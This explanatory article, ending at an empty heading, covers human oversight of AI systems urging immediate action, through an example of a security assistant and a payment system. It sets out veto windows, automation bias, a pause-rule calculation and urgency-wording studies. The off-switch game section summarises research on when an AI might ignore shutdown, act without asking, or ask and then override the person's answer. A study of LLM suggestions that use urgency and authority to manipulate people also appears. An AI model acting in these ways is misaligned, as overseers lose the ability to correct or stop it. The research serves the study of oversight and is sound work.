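# Pausing or Overriding an AI That Says to Act Now

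## What does it mean to pause or override an AI's recommendation?

Pausing an artificial intelligence (AI) system that recommends acting at once means putting a delay, under human control, between its recommendation and the action taking effect. Overriding it means rejecting, changing or reversing what it recommends or does. Both are forms of human oversight, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. AI systems advise people in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms, and a growing number can also carry out what they advise. Much of the vocabulary for overseeing them comes from aviation and the debate over autonomous weapons. It now applies to ordinary users too, because AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) ask their users to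 approve actions along the way.

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI security assistant to monitor its network. At two in the morning, the assistant messages the manager on call that the payment system is under attack and that she should disconnect it now. If the assistant is right, waiting gives an intruder time to copy more customers' card details. If it is wrong, disconnecting the system stops sales for no reason. The manager has a laptop, access to the network logs and a colleague she could wake.

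### Four powers

She may be able to reject the advice by closing the alert and leaving the payment system connected. She may also be able to delay the decision, for instance to read the logs for ten minutes. She can still accept or reject the advice afterward, although in a real attack a long enough delay has the same result as a rejection. While she checks, she can also take a holding action, a limited and reversible step that reduces the harm waiting could cause. For example, she could block the one staff account that the intruder seems to be using, which would let the shop keep selling in the meantime.

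Once the disconnection has begun, she can no longer reject or delay it, and she needs a way to halt it. A stop control is the button, command or procedure a person uses to halt an AI system that is already acting. To disconnect a payment system, the assistant has to close the links to the card processor, cancel payments in progress and shut down servers. If she stops it halfway, the company may have servers that still charge cards but no longer record orders. A stop control therefore has to bring the system to a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm, and somebody has to work out beforehand what that state is.

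Once the disconnection is complete, she can only reverse it. Reconnecting the system restores the shop but not the sales it lost overnight. Waiting can cause permanent losses too, because disconnecting the system after an intruder has copied card details doesn't undo the copying.

Under the EU's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers should be able to intervene and to reverse, override and disregard outputs. Their summary does not list delay separately. A person who may disregard an output can presumably wait before doing so, but only if the system also waits, which depends on how the company has set it up.

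### What happens when nobody answers

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant only advises. It has no access to the payment system's controls, so the manager has to log in and disconnect the system herself. In another, the assistant prepares the disconnection and sends an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow one specific action before the AI carries it out, which the manager can approve with one tap. The company could also give the manager a veto window, a period after which the AI acts unless a person objects. For example, the assistant announces that it will disconnect the system in five minutes and does so if it receives no reply.

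Suppose that she sleeps through the message.

| Arrangement | No answer, and the attack is real | No answer, and the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only advises | The intruder keeps access | The shop stays open |
| The AI acts after approval | The intruder keeps access | The shop stays open |
| The AI acts unless vetoed | The system goes offline and the intruder loses access | Sales stop for nothing |

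Whether an AI gives advice or asks for approval to act, its recommendation isn't carried out if nobody answers. The two differ in how much work a person has to do after saying yes. A manager who has to log in and disconnect the servers by hand has far more chances to notice that something looks odd than one who taps a button.

The move from approval to veto is the larger one, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on it. A human is "in the loop" if the process can produce no output without that person's contribution, a role the paper compares to a gate. A human is "on the loop" if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it, which is more like the role of a switch. Baum and Laux point out that a widely used scale of automation places approval at level 5 and the veto window at level 6, as though the only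 difference were a small increase in the machine's authority. In their view, the human's role changes in kind between those levels. The payment system supports this view, because changing one software setting reverses what happens when the manager is asleep.

Sources define "human in the loop" differently. By Baum and Laux's test, a manager who only receives advice is in the loop, because nothing happens without her. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls that arrangement "AI-in-the-loop" and keeps "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI makes most decisions and people handle exceptions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) is closer to Baum and Laux. It defines a human in the loop as someone who approves every consequential action before it runs, and a human on the loop as someone who monitors and intervenes on exceptions.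 It uses "out of the loop" for an agent that acts alone with occasional guidance. A buyer therefore learns rather little from hearing that a product has a human in the loop. Asking what the product does when the human fails to reply is more informative.

Being on the loop can also mean getting no message at all. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes a version in which the person decides when to intervene without being asked. Its example is customer service software from Salesforce, in which supervisors watch live transcripts of an AI's conversations and transfer a chat to a human agent when they think it necessary. Under that arrangement, the manager on call would have to notice the disconnection on a dashboard in time, without the warning that a veto window provides. If she only reads the logs the next morning, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous review,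 she can change how the assistant behaves in future, but the night's disconnection has already taken effect.

One person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The retailer could let its assistant isolate an infected laptop without approval but require approval for the payment system. Designers of coding agents already mix the arrangements. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examined a public collection of agent set-ups and found that 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive or financial, or that affected live or outside systems.

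Under a veto window, a manager's silence can mean that the manager checked the logs and agreed with the assistant, or that the manager never woke up. The disconnection goes ahead either way. Baum and Laux grant that a person who watches and deliberately doesn't intervene makes no causal difference to the outcome in such a case, but they still count this as part of good oversight because that person would have prevented a faulty output. The company's records, though, may show only that nobody objected.

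### Deadlines, time pressure and wording

The assistant could have several reasons for saying "now". One possible reason is a real deadline, a time after which waiting causes a loss that someone can name and check. If the intruder will finish copying the card database at 2:20, then 2:20 is a real deadline, and the manager can test the claim by looking at how much data has left the network.

Time pressure means having less time for a decision than careful checking would take, so it depends on the person as well as the deadline. If twenty minutes remain, a network engineer who needs five to read the logs is under no time pressure, but a manager who needs forty is under a lot.

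Urgency framing is wording or presentation that pressures people to act immediately, whether or not there is a real deadline. Capital letters, a red banner or a countdown can do this.

In a real attack on the payment system, a real deadline, time pressure and urgency framing would probably arrive together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone. Suppose the assistant notes in a calm weekly summary that a security certificate expires on Friday at midnight, after which the shop cannot take cards. That is a real deadline, but the manager has days to meet it and the wording isn't urgent. If a company rule gives staff two minutes to answer every alert, a plainly worded alert about a routine update that takes ten minutes to check puts the manager under time pressure, even if the update could wait a week without harm. A red banner reading "ACT NOW" above a failed log-in from last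 month, seen by a manager with a free afternoon, is urgency framing without a deadline or time pressure.

Keeping them apart helps because they have different remedies. If the manager doubts the deadline, she can ask what exactly the company will lose, and when. Time pressure calls for a quicker check or more time, which a holding action can sometimes provide. For example, if blocking the staff account stops the copying, the 2:20 deadline no longer matters. Urgency framing comes from how the message is written, and she can do little about it at two in the morning except recognise it. Whether ten minutes of checking are worthwhile is a separate question that depends on how likely the attack is and how much harm each mistake would do.

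### Following wrong advice

A manager with all of these powers may still follow the assistant's recommendation simply because the assistant made it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when there is evidence against it. The psychologist Linda Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contradictory information, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

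The manager makes an error of commission if she follows the assistant's recommendation to disconnect the payment system even though the log in front of her shows that the "attack" is the company's own nightly backup. She makes an error of omission if the assistant sends no alert, so she never opens the log and misses a real theft recorded there. The powers to reject, delay, halt and reverse help only against errors of commission, because in an error of omission the assistant has made no recommendation to override.

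The best-known illustration is a flight simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which compared how crews handled an engine shutdown with electronic checklists and with a paper one. Mosier later described the scenario in a book chapter. A two-engine airliner takes off from San Francisco after a report of birds near the runway. The fire warning for the left engine lights up briefly, and an electronic checklist appears with the steps for an engine fire, including shutting that engine down. But the gauges show the left engine faltering for a few moments and recovering, while the right engine deteriorates rapidly. The electronic aids show nothing about the right engine. A crew that follows the checklist shuts down the left engine and has only the worse one left.

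*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots followed the faulty automated checklist, while 25% made the same error with a traditional one. The abstract of the 1992 paper gives no percentages, but it supports the direction of this result, warning that more automatic checklist procedures discourage crews from gathering information. The later accounts differ slightly. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the engine in question was not on fire, whereas in Mosier's version it had set off a fire warning and was the healthier of the two. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) repeats the figures but gives the 75% as a share of crews, not of individual pilots.

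The unit matters because the percentages may be based on very small numbers. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a simulator test of two electronic checklists and a paper one with twelve crews from a single airline. If the engine-fire figures come from those crews, divided equally among the three checklists, each group had four crews, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

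Firmer evidence comes from an experiment in Skitka's report. Eighty students did a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, so their detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a human reviewer catches, was about 35%. These were students at a desk, with no lives at stake, but professional pilots did no better in a simulated flight that Aviation Today reports. Virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. The experimenters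 had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to act on.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that following wrong advice counts as automation bias only where contrary evidence was available, and they exclude errors by people who had an unreasonable workload or too little time to verify anything. They call the bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence and strong when a person knows of it and defers to the machine anyway. On this view, a manager with ninety seconds to decide and no access to the logs is not biased if she disconnects on a false alarm, and the fault lies with whoever set the time limit. Training her to be more sceptical would not give her more time to check.

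### Rejecting good advice

People also err in the opposite direction. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing work by Dietvorst and others from 2015, describe algorithm aversion as a pattern in which people discount, avoid or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even though it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. The last condition is essential because it makes sense to ignore an assistant that is usually wrong. But if the assistant is right more often than the manager, and she dismisses tonight's alarm because last month's was false, letting the intruder keep copying, she shows algorithm aversion.

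*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses broader terms that describe what people do without specifying their motive. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires a person to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Under-reliance can lead to worse results, as Skitka's students show. The aid led them into many errors, but it raised their overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89 because its prompts were mostly right. A student who ignored it altogether would have avoided the errors of commission but probably done worse overall. The detection rate doesn't measure this loss because it counts only the wrong recommendations. A manager who rejects every alarm has a detection rate of 100%, even though she leaves the payment system connected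 through every real attack.

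## When is waiting worth its cost?

Six quantities determine whether the manager on call should read the logs before she disconnects the payment system. Her company can estimate them in advance and turn the answer into a standing instruction, since few people will do the arithmetic at two in the morning. The figures below are invented. Dollar amounts are in thousands and are measured relative to leaving the system connected, which is set at zero.

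| Symbol | Meaning | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the advice is wrong | 0.3 |
| L | Loss from acting on wrong advice | 100 |
| B | Benefit of acting on right advice | 200 |
| c | Cost of delay when the advice is right | 10 |
| d | Detection rate | 0.6 |
| f | Chance of rejecting right advice | 0.05 |

The value of p, the probability that an alarm is false, should come from the assistant's record. If three of its last ten alarms of this kind were false, p is about 0.3, however urgent the current message looks.

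### The pause rule

If the manager disconnects at once, she gains B when the attack is real and loses L when it isn't. On average that yields:

(1 − p)B − pL = 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 110

If she pauses to check, she accepts 95% of the real alarms and collects the benefit minus the cost of the delay. She also still acts on the 40% of false alarms that she fails to catch. Pausing yields:

(1 − p)(1 − f)(B − c) − p(1 − d)L = 0.7 × 0.95 × 190 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 114.35

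The delay costs nothing when the alarm is false, because nobody is copying card details while she reads. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the rule. Pausing wins when:

pdL > (1 − p)[fB + (1 − f)c]

Checking prevents a loss of 18 (the left side) and causes a loss of 13.65 (the right side). Of that 13.65, 7 comes from real alarms that she wrongly rejects and 6.65 from delay on the real alarms she accepts.

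Pausing is therefore better by $4,350, a small margin on a decision worth more than $100,000. A perfect, instant check would be worth $30,000, the whole expected loss from false alarms, but her mistakes and the delay eliminate most of that benefit.

Small changes reverse the answer because the margin is so thin. If the delay loses her more than about 16.5, she should disconnect at once. If her detection rate falls to 20%, pausing yields only 102.35, and it would be the worse choice even if the delay did no harm, because she would lose more by rejecting real alarms than she gained by catching false ones. With the other figures unchanged, she needs a detection rate of about 46% for pausing to be worthwhile. By these numbers, Skitka's students, who caught about 35% of the wrong directives, would have done better to act at once.

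The manager also has less reason to check when the assistant is more reliable. Once fewer than about a quarter of its alarms are false, the manager should disconnect before checking. The rule favours immediate action even more when delay is very harmful and there are only seconds to catch an error, which is consistent with the requirement that pilots obey certain collision warnings.

She can also use the rule to decide how long to pause. Each extra minute she spends reading the logs raises both the detection rate and the cost of delay. In this example, one more percentage point of detection is worth $300, while an extra $1,000 of damage by a real intruder costs $665 on average, because it matters only when the attack is real and she goes on to act. So if an intruder could do $1,000 of damage in a minute, waiting that minute is worthwhile only if it raises her detection rate by more than about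 two points. She will probably learn most in the first few minutes, and the cost of delay can jump at a real deadline, so a short pause may be worthwhile even when a long one isn't.

### Making the pause cheaper

Suppose the intruder is copying cards quickly, so that the same ten minutes would cost 40. Pausing now yields 94.4, well below the 110 from acting at once. But the manager can first block the suspect staff account, a holding action that costs 3 in disrupted work and cuts the cost of delay to 5:

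0.7 × 0.95 × 195 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 − 3 = 114.675

Pausing is again the better choice, by about 4.7. Blocking the account loses her 3 whether the alarm is real or false, so a holding action has to do little damage. If the block lost her more than about 7.7, disconnecting at once would be better.

The block also has to work. If the intruder has a second account, the delay still costs 40 and she has spent another 3. Unless she can quickly see that the block has failed, it needs to work about four times in five to justify the pause. A company can test this in advance, for instance by checking whether blocking an account also ends its open sessions.

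### What urgent wording does to the sum

Urgency framing can affect two of the six quantities. One is the manager's estimate of the cost of delay, which it can raise. Suppose the true cost is 10, but a red banner and a countdown convince her that it is 40. Pausing now looks like a mistake by her own figures, so she disconnects at once and gives up the $4,350 that the pause would have been worth on average.

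It can also lower her actual detection rate. If she pauses but skims the logs in a hurry, and catches 20% of false alarms instead of 60%, she would have done better to follow the advice immediately. A company that adds a review step and then rushes the reviewer can end up worse off than one with no review.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a standard way to model the effect of hurry, in which a person compares two options with some random error added to the value of each. The error rarely matters when the options differ greatly in value, but when they are close the choice approaches a coin toss. The paper notes that people under time pressure may choose at random. A manager who did so would reject half of the false alarms and half of the real ones, and her pause would yield 51.5, less than half of what she would get by obeying.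 Random choice is a modelling assumption, and it takes experiments to show how far wording and deadlines move real people towards it.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The manager can reconnect the payment system later, an option the pause rule leaves out. Suppose she disconnects first, then reads the logs with the same accuracy. If she finds a false alarm, she reconnects, having lost 20 in sales instead of 100. Suppose too that she gains nothing if she wrongly reconnects during a real attack. Acting first and checking later then yields 117.4, compared with 114.35 from checking first. If the assistant had instead recommended wiping the servers, with no backup, a later check could not repair a mistake. With the same stakes, acting immediately would yield 110 and checking first 114.35, so pausing would be better.

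Economists worked out the general principle for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions to develop natural areas when the value of preserving them is uncertain, and Claude Henry published related work the same year. Because clearing a forest can't be undone, clearing it now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. An ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out the value of that chance, which economists call quasi-option value.

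The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest whose future worth may be high or low. Preserving the forest forever yields 320 if its worth is high and 60 if it is low. Waiting one period to find out also yields 320 if it is high, but 140 if it is low, because the owner can then switch to farming. In this example, waiting also beats clearing the forest at once.

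The argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn something during the delay. If the manager can't read network logs and has nobody to wake for help, she will learn nothing in ten minutes, so waiting won't improve her decision even if the action is permanent.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example while an intruder is copying card details. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where money spent on controls may be unrecoverable, but so is the warming that builds up during a delay. "Never rush an irreversible action" is therefore incomplete advice, because the manager has to compare the permanent losses from acting with those from waiting.

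*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes two quantities that are both called option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning once the decision-maker has preserved the asset, while the option value used in investment theory is the net value of preserving it. In the original payment example, once the manager has paused, reading the logs is worth 11.35 more than disconnecting after ten minutes without reading them. Subtracting the average loss of 7 from the delay leaves a net value of 4.35. A vendor that advertises the 11.35 figure for its review tool is leaving out the loss from waiting.

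The size of these values varies in practice. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The same is probably true of alarms, so a company that has never estimated what an hour offline costs should do that first.

### The off-switch game

So far the manager has decided whether to wait. If an AI could disconnect the system by itself, would it have any reason to wait for her? *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this question using a model of one human and one robot. The robot can act, which gives the human some benefit or harm of size U. It can switch itself off, which gives zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to get the best result for the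 human, but only the human knows whether U is positive or negative.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Its expected result is never worse than if it acted alone, and is strictly better whenever it believes U could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. In the payment example, a manager who made no mistakes and took no time would raise the expected result from 110 to 140.

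The gain from waiting comes from the robot's uncertainty about U. If it knew U for certain, deferring to a perfect human would gain nothing, and deferring to a human who might err could only make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that are uncertain about their objectives, but they warn that too much uncertainty makes a machine ineffective.

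The model is an argument about incentives, not a description of an existing product. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that nothing in present AI designs obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected benefit. The result also depends on the robot having the same goals as the human. If its goals differ, the argument gives it no reason to wait. The manager's pause rule doesn't need that assumption, because it uses only the assistant's record and the consequences.

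### When the human errs or takes time

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgment is poor. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) model a human who errs at one rate when the action is good and at another when it is bad. Their value of asking matches the pause rule without the cost of delay, so a robot that shares the manager's goals and estimates would give her errors exactly the weight she should give them.

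Even a small rate of error in a person's answers can make asking worse than acting. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. It believes her benefit lies anywhere between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first raises that to 40.5, since Alice refuses in the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. If her answer misrepresents her wishes more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by not asking. This threshold is low because Rob starts out confident that Alice will benefit and the possible loss is small, so a mistaken refusal loses far more than a correct one saves.

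Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask in such a case if his initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If the robot defers only when its starting beliefs are sound, designers have to get those beliefs right instead. Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. With a 2% error rate, Rob could ask Alice and then book the hotel whatever she said, so the approval prompt would give her no power to override him.

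*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a formula for how confidence, uncertainty and human error affect whether an AI should wait. It assumes that the AI's beliefs about the benefit of acting follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that β measures how erratic the human is. The AI does at least as well by waiting when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. If haste doubled β, half the expected benefit would be enough for the AI to stop waiting. An AI that knew its urgent message had flustered the manager would therefore have less reason to wait for her answer.

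A separate problem is that a person must spend time and effort evaluating a proposal while the AI waits, as Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. The original game has no penalty for asking. They describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate, which would make it safe but practically useless. In Neth's hotel example, the benefit of asking is only half a point, so a delay that lost Alice one point would outweigh it.

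Freedman and Gleave also show why "wait" should be a separate reply from "stop". Suppose a robot has 100 rounds to act and proposes something harmful in the first. If the human can only approve the proposal or shut the robot down, a robot that shares the human's goals has a reason to ignore the shutdown, because it might find something useful to do in the remaining 99. A third reply that blocks the proposal but leaves the robot running removes that reason, because a human who still chooses shutdown is signalling that no other action is worth trying. Similarly, a "not yet" button would let the manager ask for ten minutes without seeming to reject the assistant.

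### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human has all the relevant knowledge, but a security assistant may have read thousands of log entries that the manager has never seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the AI has information the human lacks, its best choice can be to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and asking takes no time or effort. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code suits. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, while running 1.0 code on version 2.0 merely fails.

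If the AI always asks, the user has to guess which code it holds, and her best policy earns an average of 1. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, where a mistake would be serious, the average rises to 1.75. Giving the human more information doesn't always help either, since Garber and colleagues found cases in which the AI's best policy is then to ask less.

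An AI's warnings can also fail because it knows something the human doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. To her the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which makes the expected value +49, so she would let the robot proceed. If the robot asks her to decide and the request doesn't change her estimate, she approves the grab, and the request reduces the payoff by 100 without changing her decision. The robot's best response is then to make the grab without asking, and the load falls.

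The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from the request that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the grab. Even with a 50% chance that the operator is someone who wouldn't object to the grab, this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than never asking. Tong suggests designing interfaces so that requests are credible, or rare enough to be informative. Otherwise the operator learns about the hazard only after an accident, which would happen soon in this example because 90% of grabs from the faulty shelf end in a dropped item or a toppled stack.

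## Do urgent wording and short deadlines make people follow wrong advice?

The payment example assumed that a hurried manager catches fewer false alarms, which experiments only partly support. People who are short of time usually give an AI's advice more weight, but they don't always follow more wrong advice. Researchers have tested urgent wording much less than time limits, and readers react to urgent messages in opposite ways.

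### How urgent wording could reduce checking

If the manager has twenty minutes before the intruder finishes copying the cards, and needs ten to read the logs, she is under no time pressure. An alert in red capitals doesn't change either number, but it can make her feel that she has only two minutes. She may then glance at just the first screen of the log and miss the nightly backup that would explain the traffic.

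*Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, a review of research on online fraud, describes how urgency might mislead people in phishing, where a message imitates a trusted sender to obtain a click, a password or money. Readers concentrate on the urgent phrases and tend to overlook signs of fraud in the source, grammar and spelling. People who feel hurried also base their choices on fewer features. The review also notes contrary results, in which demanding a quick decision made no difference to how people processed a phishing email.

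If this account is right, urgent wording should make people act faster and check less, whether the advice is good or bad. But readers could also treat the wording as evidence of whether the advice is right. Suppose that 30% of the assistant's alarms are false, as before, and that it writes urgently in 80% of real attacks but only 40% of false alarms. An urgent alarm is then false about 18% of the time, which is low enough, under the earlier figures, for the manager to disconnect before checking. If the assistant writes urgently every time, she learns nothing from the wording and the figure stays at 30%. In an inbox full of scams, the same wording is a reason for suspicion. So a rise in compliance doesn't by itself show that people have stopped thinking.

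### AI replies that press for action

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, gave 120 people twelve tasks each. In each task, the participant accepted or rejected a suggestion from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some suggestions were neutral, while others used urgency, expert authority, majority opinion or an appeal to the common good. On the paper's vulnerability index, which runs from 0 to 1, urgent suggestions scored 0.53 and neutral ones 0.22. The mildest urgent suggestions scored 0.37 and the strongest 0.69.

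Urgency may explain little of this large gap. The "emotional urgency" condition combines scarcity, fear and time pressure. A reply such as "your savings could be gone by midnight" both frightens the reader and sets a deadline, so the experiment can't separate the effects of fear and time pressure. Appeals to the common good, which need no deadline, scored 0.46, so most of the gap between urgent and neutral replies could come from pushiness in general.

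The index also combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, and the paper gives no separate figure for how often people complied. If the three parts had equal weight, a reply that raised emotional reaction from 0.1 to 0.7 would add 0.2 to the index even if every participant rejected the suggestion. Read literally, the formula also counts a loss of trust in AI as vulnerability, even in people who lost trust because they saw through the message. The results don't distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. The paper gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one passage and 0.90 in another, and the reported effect size is about twice what the accompanying test result implies. The study is some evidence that pushy replies affect people, but it doesn't measure how often urgent wording leads them to make mistakes.

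Tone can also make no difference. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025), 845 people answered the same questions three times: without AI, with an AI explanation in a neutral tone, and with the same content in an assigned tone, such as formal or humorous. Tone had no overall effect on how much people wanted to watch a film or on their estimates of whether a defendant would reoffend. It did affect how far they agreed with opinions on controversial topics, where the humorous tone had a different effect from the neutral, formal and authoritative ones.

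None of the tones was urgent. The closest was the authoritative tone, which the experimenters defined as confident, persuasive and commanding. Its overall effect on decisions did not differ significantly from that of the neutral tone in any of the three scenarios. Asif and colleagues found their largest effect for authority, but the replies in their study cited experts and institutions, while the authoritative replies here only had a confident tone. The design may also understate the effect of tone. Unlike a manager reading an alert at night, participants had already answered each question twice before they saw the assigned tone, and people tend to stick with their answers.

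### Urgency in scam messages

Research on scams offers more evidence about urgency, but scams are an imperfect comparison for AI advice. Scammers are hostile, and people lose nothing by ignoring a scam, whereas a manager who ignores a real alarm may lose a great deal.

Several studies link urgency to more clicks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an analysis by Williams, Hinds and Joinson of simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public organisation. Staff clicked more often on emails with urgent cues, and more often still on those that invoked authority. But there were only nine emails, and they presumably differed in subject and sender as well as urgency. Those differences could explain the extra clicks, however many employees received the emails.

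*Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) found that people were susceptible to urgent emails about 70% of the time and to other emails about 53% of the time. Urgency had the strongest effect of the email features studied. This study, too, compared emails with and without urgent elements, so other differences between the emails could have contributed to the gap.

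A survey about fraudulent job offers provides much weaker evidence. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people paid in 4 of 11 encounters with urgent cues and in none of the 26 without. The respondents were recalling past events, and those who lost money may remember the pressure better. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 16 of the 37 people had paid, which leaves 12 payments unexplained.

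*Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes two other experiments that help separate the effects of different parts of an urgent message. In one, researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 students. The version that threatened their course registration drew clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions. This may be largely because the threatened loss was believable and mattered to the students. The other experiment, with 474 students, varied how agitating the message was separately from how pleasant and how certain it was. Agitation made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that urgent messages work by flustering people.

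Readers' own comments about urgency are more divided. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails, 52.4% of the comments that judged urgency were positive and 47.6% negative. One participant found that a 48-hour deadline made an email more convincing. Another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?"

These comments probably overstate how suspicious people are in daily life. People are already on guard when researchers ask them to explain their reaction to a doubtful message, and someone who hurried past the warning signs may not know that urgency was why.

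An experiment by Tornblad, Armstrong and colleagues comes closest to isolating the wording. In *Unrealistic Promises and Urgent Wording Differently Affect Suspicion of Phishing*, participants judged legitimate and phishing emails. The emails varied in whether they used urgent wording, independently of whether they promised a gain or threatened a loss, and of how large it was. The researchers expected participants to be most suspicious of phishing emails that were urgent and offered large gains. Participants were more suspicious of phishing emails that offered a gain, and according to the paper's full title, urgent wording and unrealistic promises affected suspicion of phishing and legitimate emails differently. Urgent wording doesn't seem to make every message more persuasive by the same amount.

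That experiment measured suspicion, though, and no AI gave advice. None of these studies compares calm and urgent wordings of the same wrong AI recommendation while giving people the same amount of time. Urgent wording could plausibly lead more people to follow the recommendation, especially when they trust the source. The retailer chose and installed its security assistant, so the manager has less reason to suspect fraud when it uses capital letters than when a stranger's email does.

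### A countdown that nobody enforces

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 316 online participants spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles, choosing a medicine for a sick alien in each. Half of them saw two timers. One counted down the session. The other recommended a minute per puzzle and turned red at zero, but nothing else happened. The remaining participants had the same 20 minutes without timers. The paper describes the timers as time pressure, but they mostly encouraged people to hurry rather than setting a real limit.

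The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of puzzles, a valid but second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Second-best answers earned half a point, so the AI scored 0.70 on its own. In the table, "faulty advice" covers both the second-best and the wrong recommendations.

| Help from the AI | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers | Agreement with faulty advice without timers | Agreement with faulty advice with timers |
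|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| A random mix of the three | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

People who saw the advice first took 76 seconds without a timer, somewhat longer than the recommended minute, and 41 seconds with one. With the timer, they also agreed with 59% of the faulty advice instead of 41%, so their detection rate fell from 59% to 41%. In the payment example, the manager needed a detection rate of about 46% for checking to be worthwhile, so after a fall of this size she would do better to skip the check. We can't take the right figure for network logs from puzzles about aliens, though, and some of the faulty advice was harmless enough to accept.

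An earlier experiment in the same paper found a much smaller effect. In it, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers in alternate blocks. When faulty advice came first, agreement with it rose only from 0.51 without timers to 0.56 with them, a difference that chance could explain. The difference was probably small because participants who had worked with timers kept up the pace in later blocks without them. Staff trained with hurried drills might also keep rushing when they have no deadline.

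### Pathologists with ten seconds

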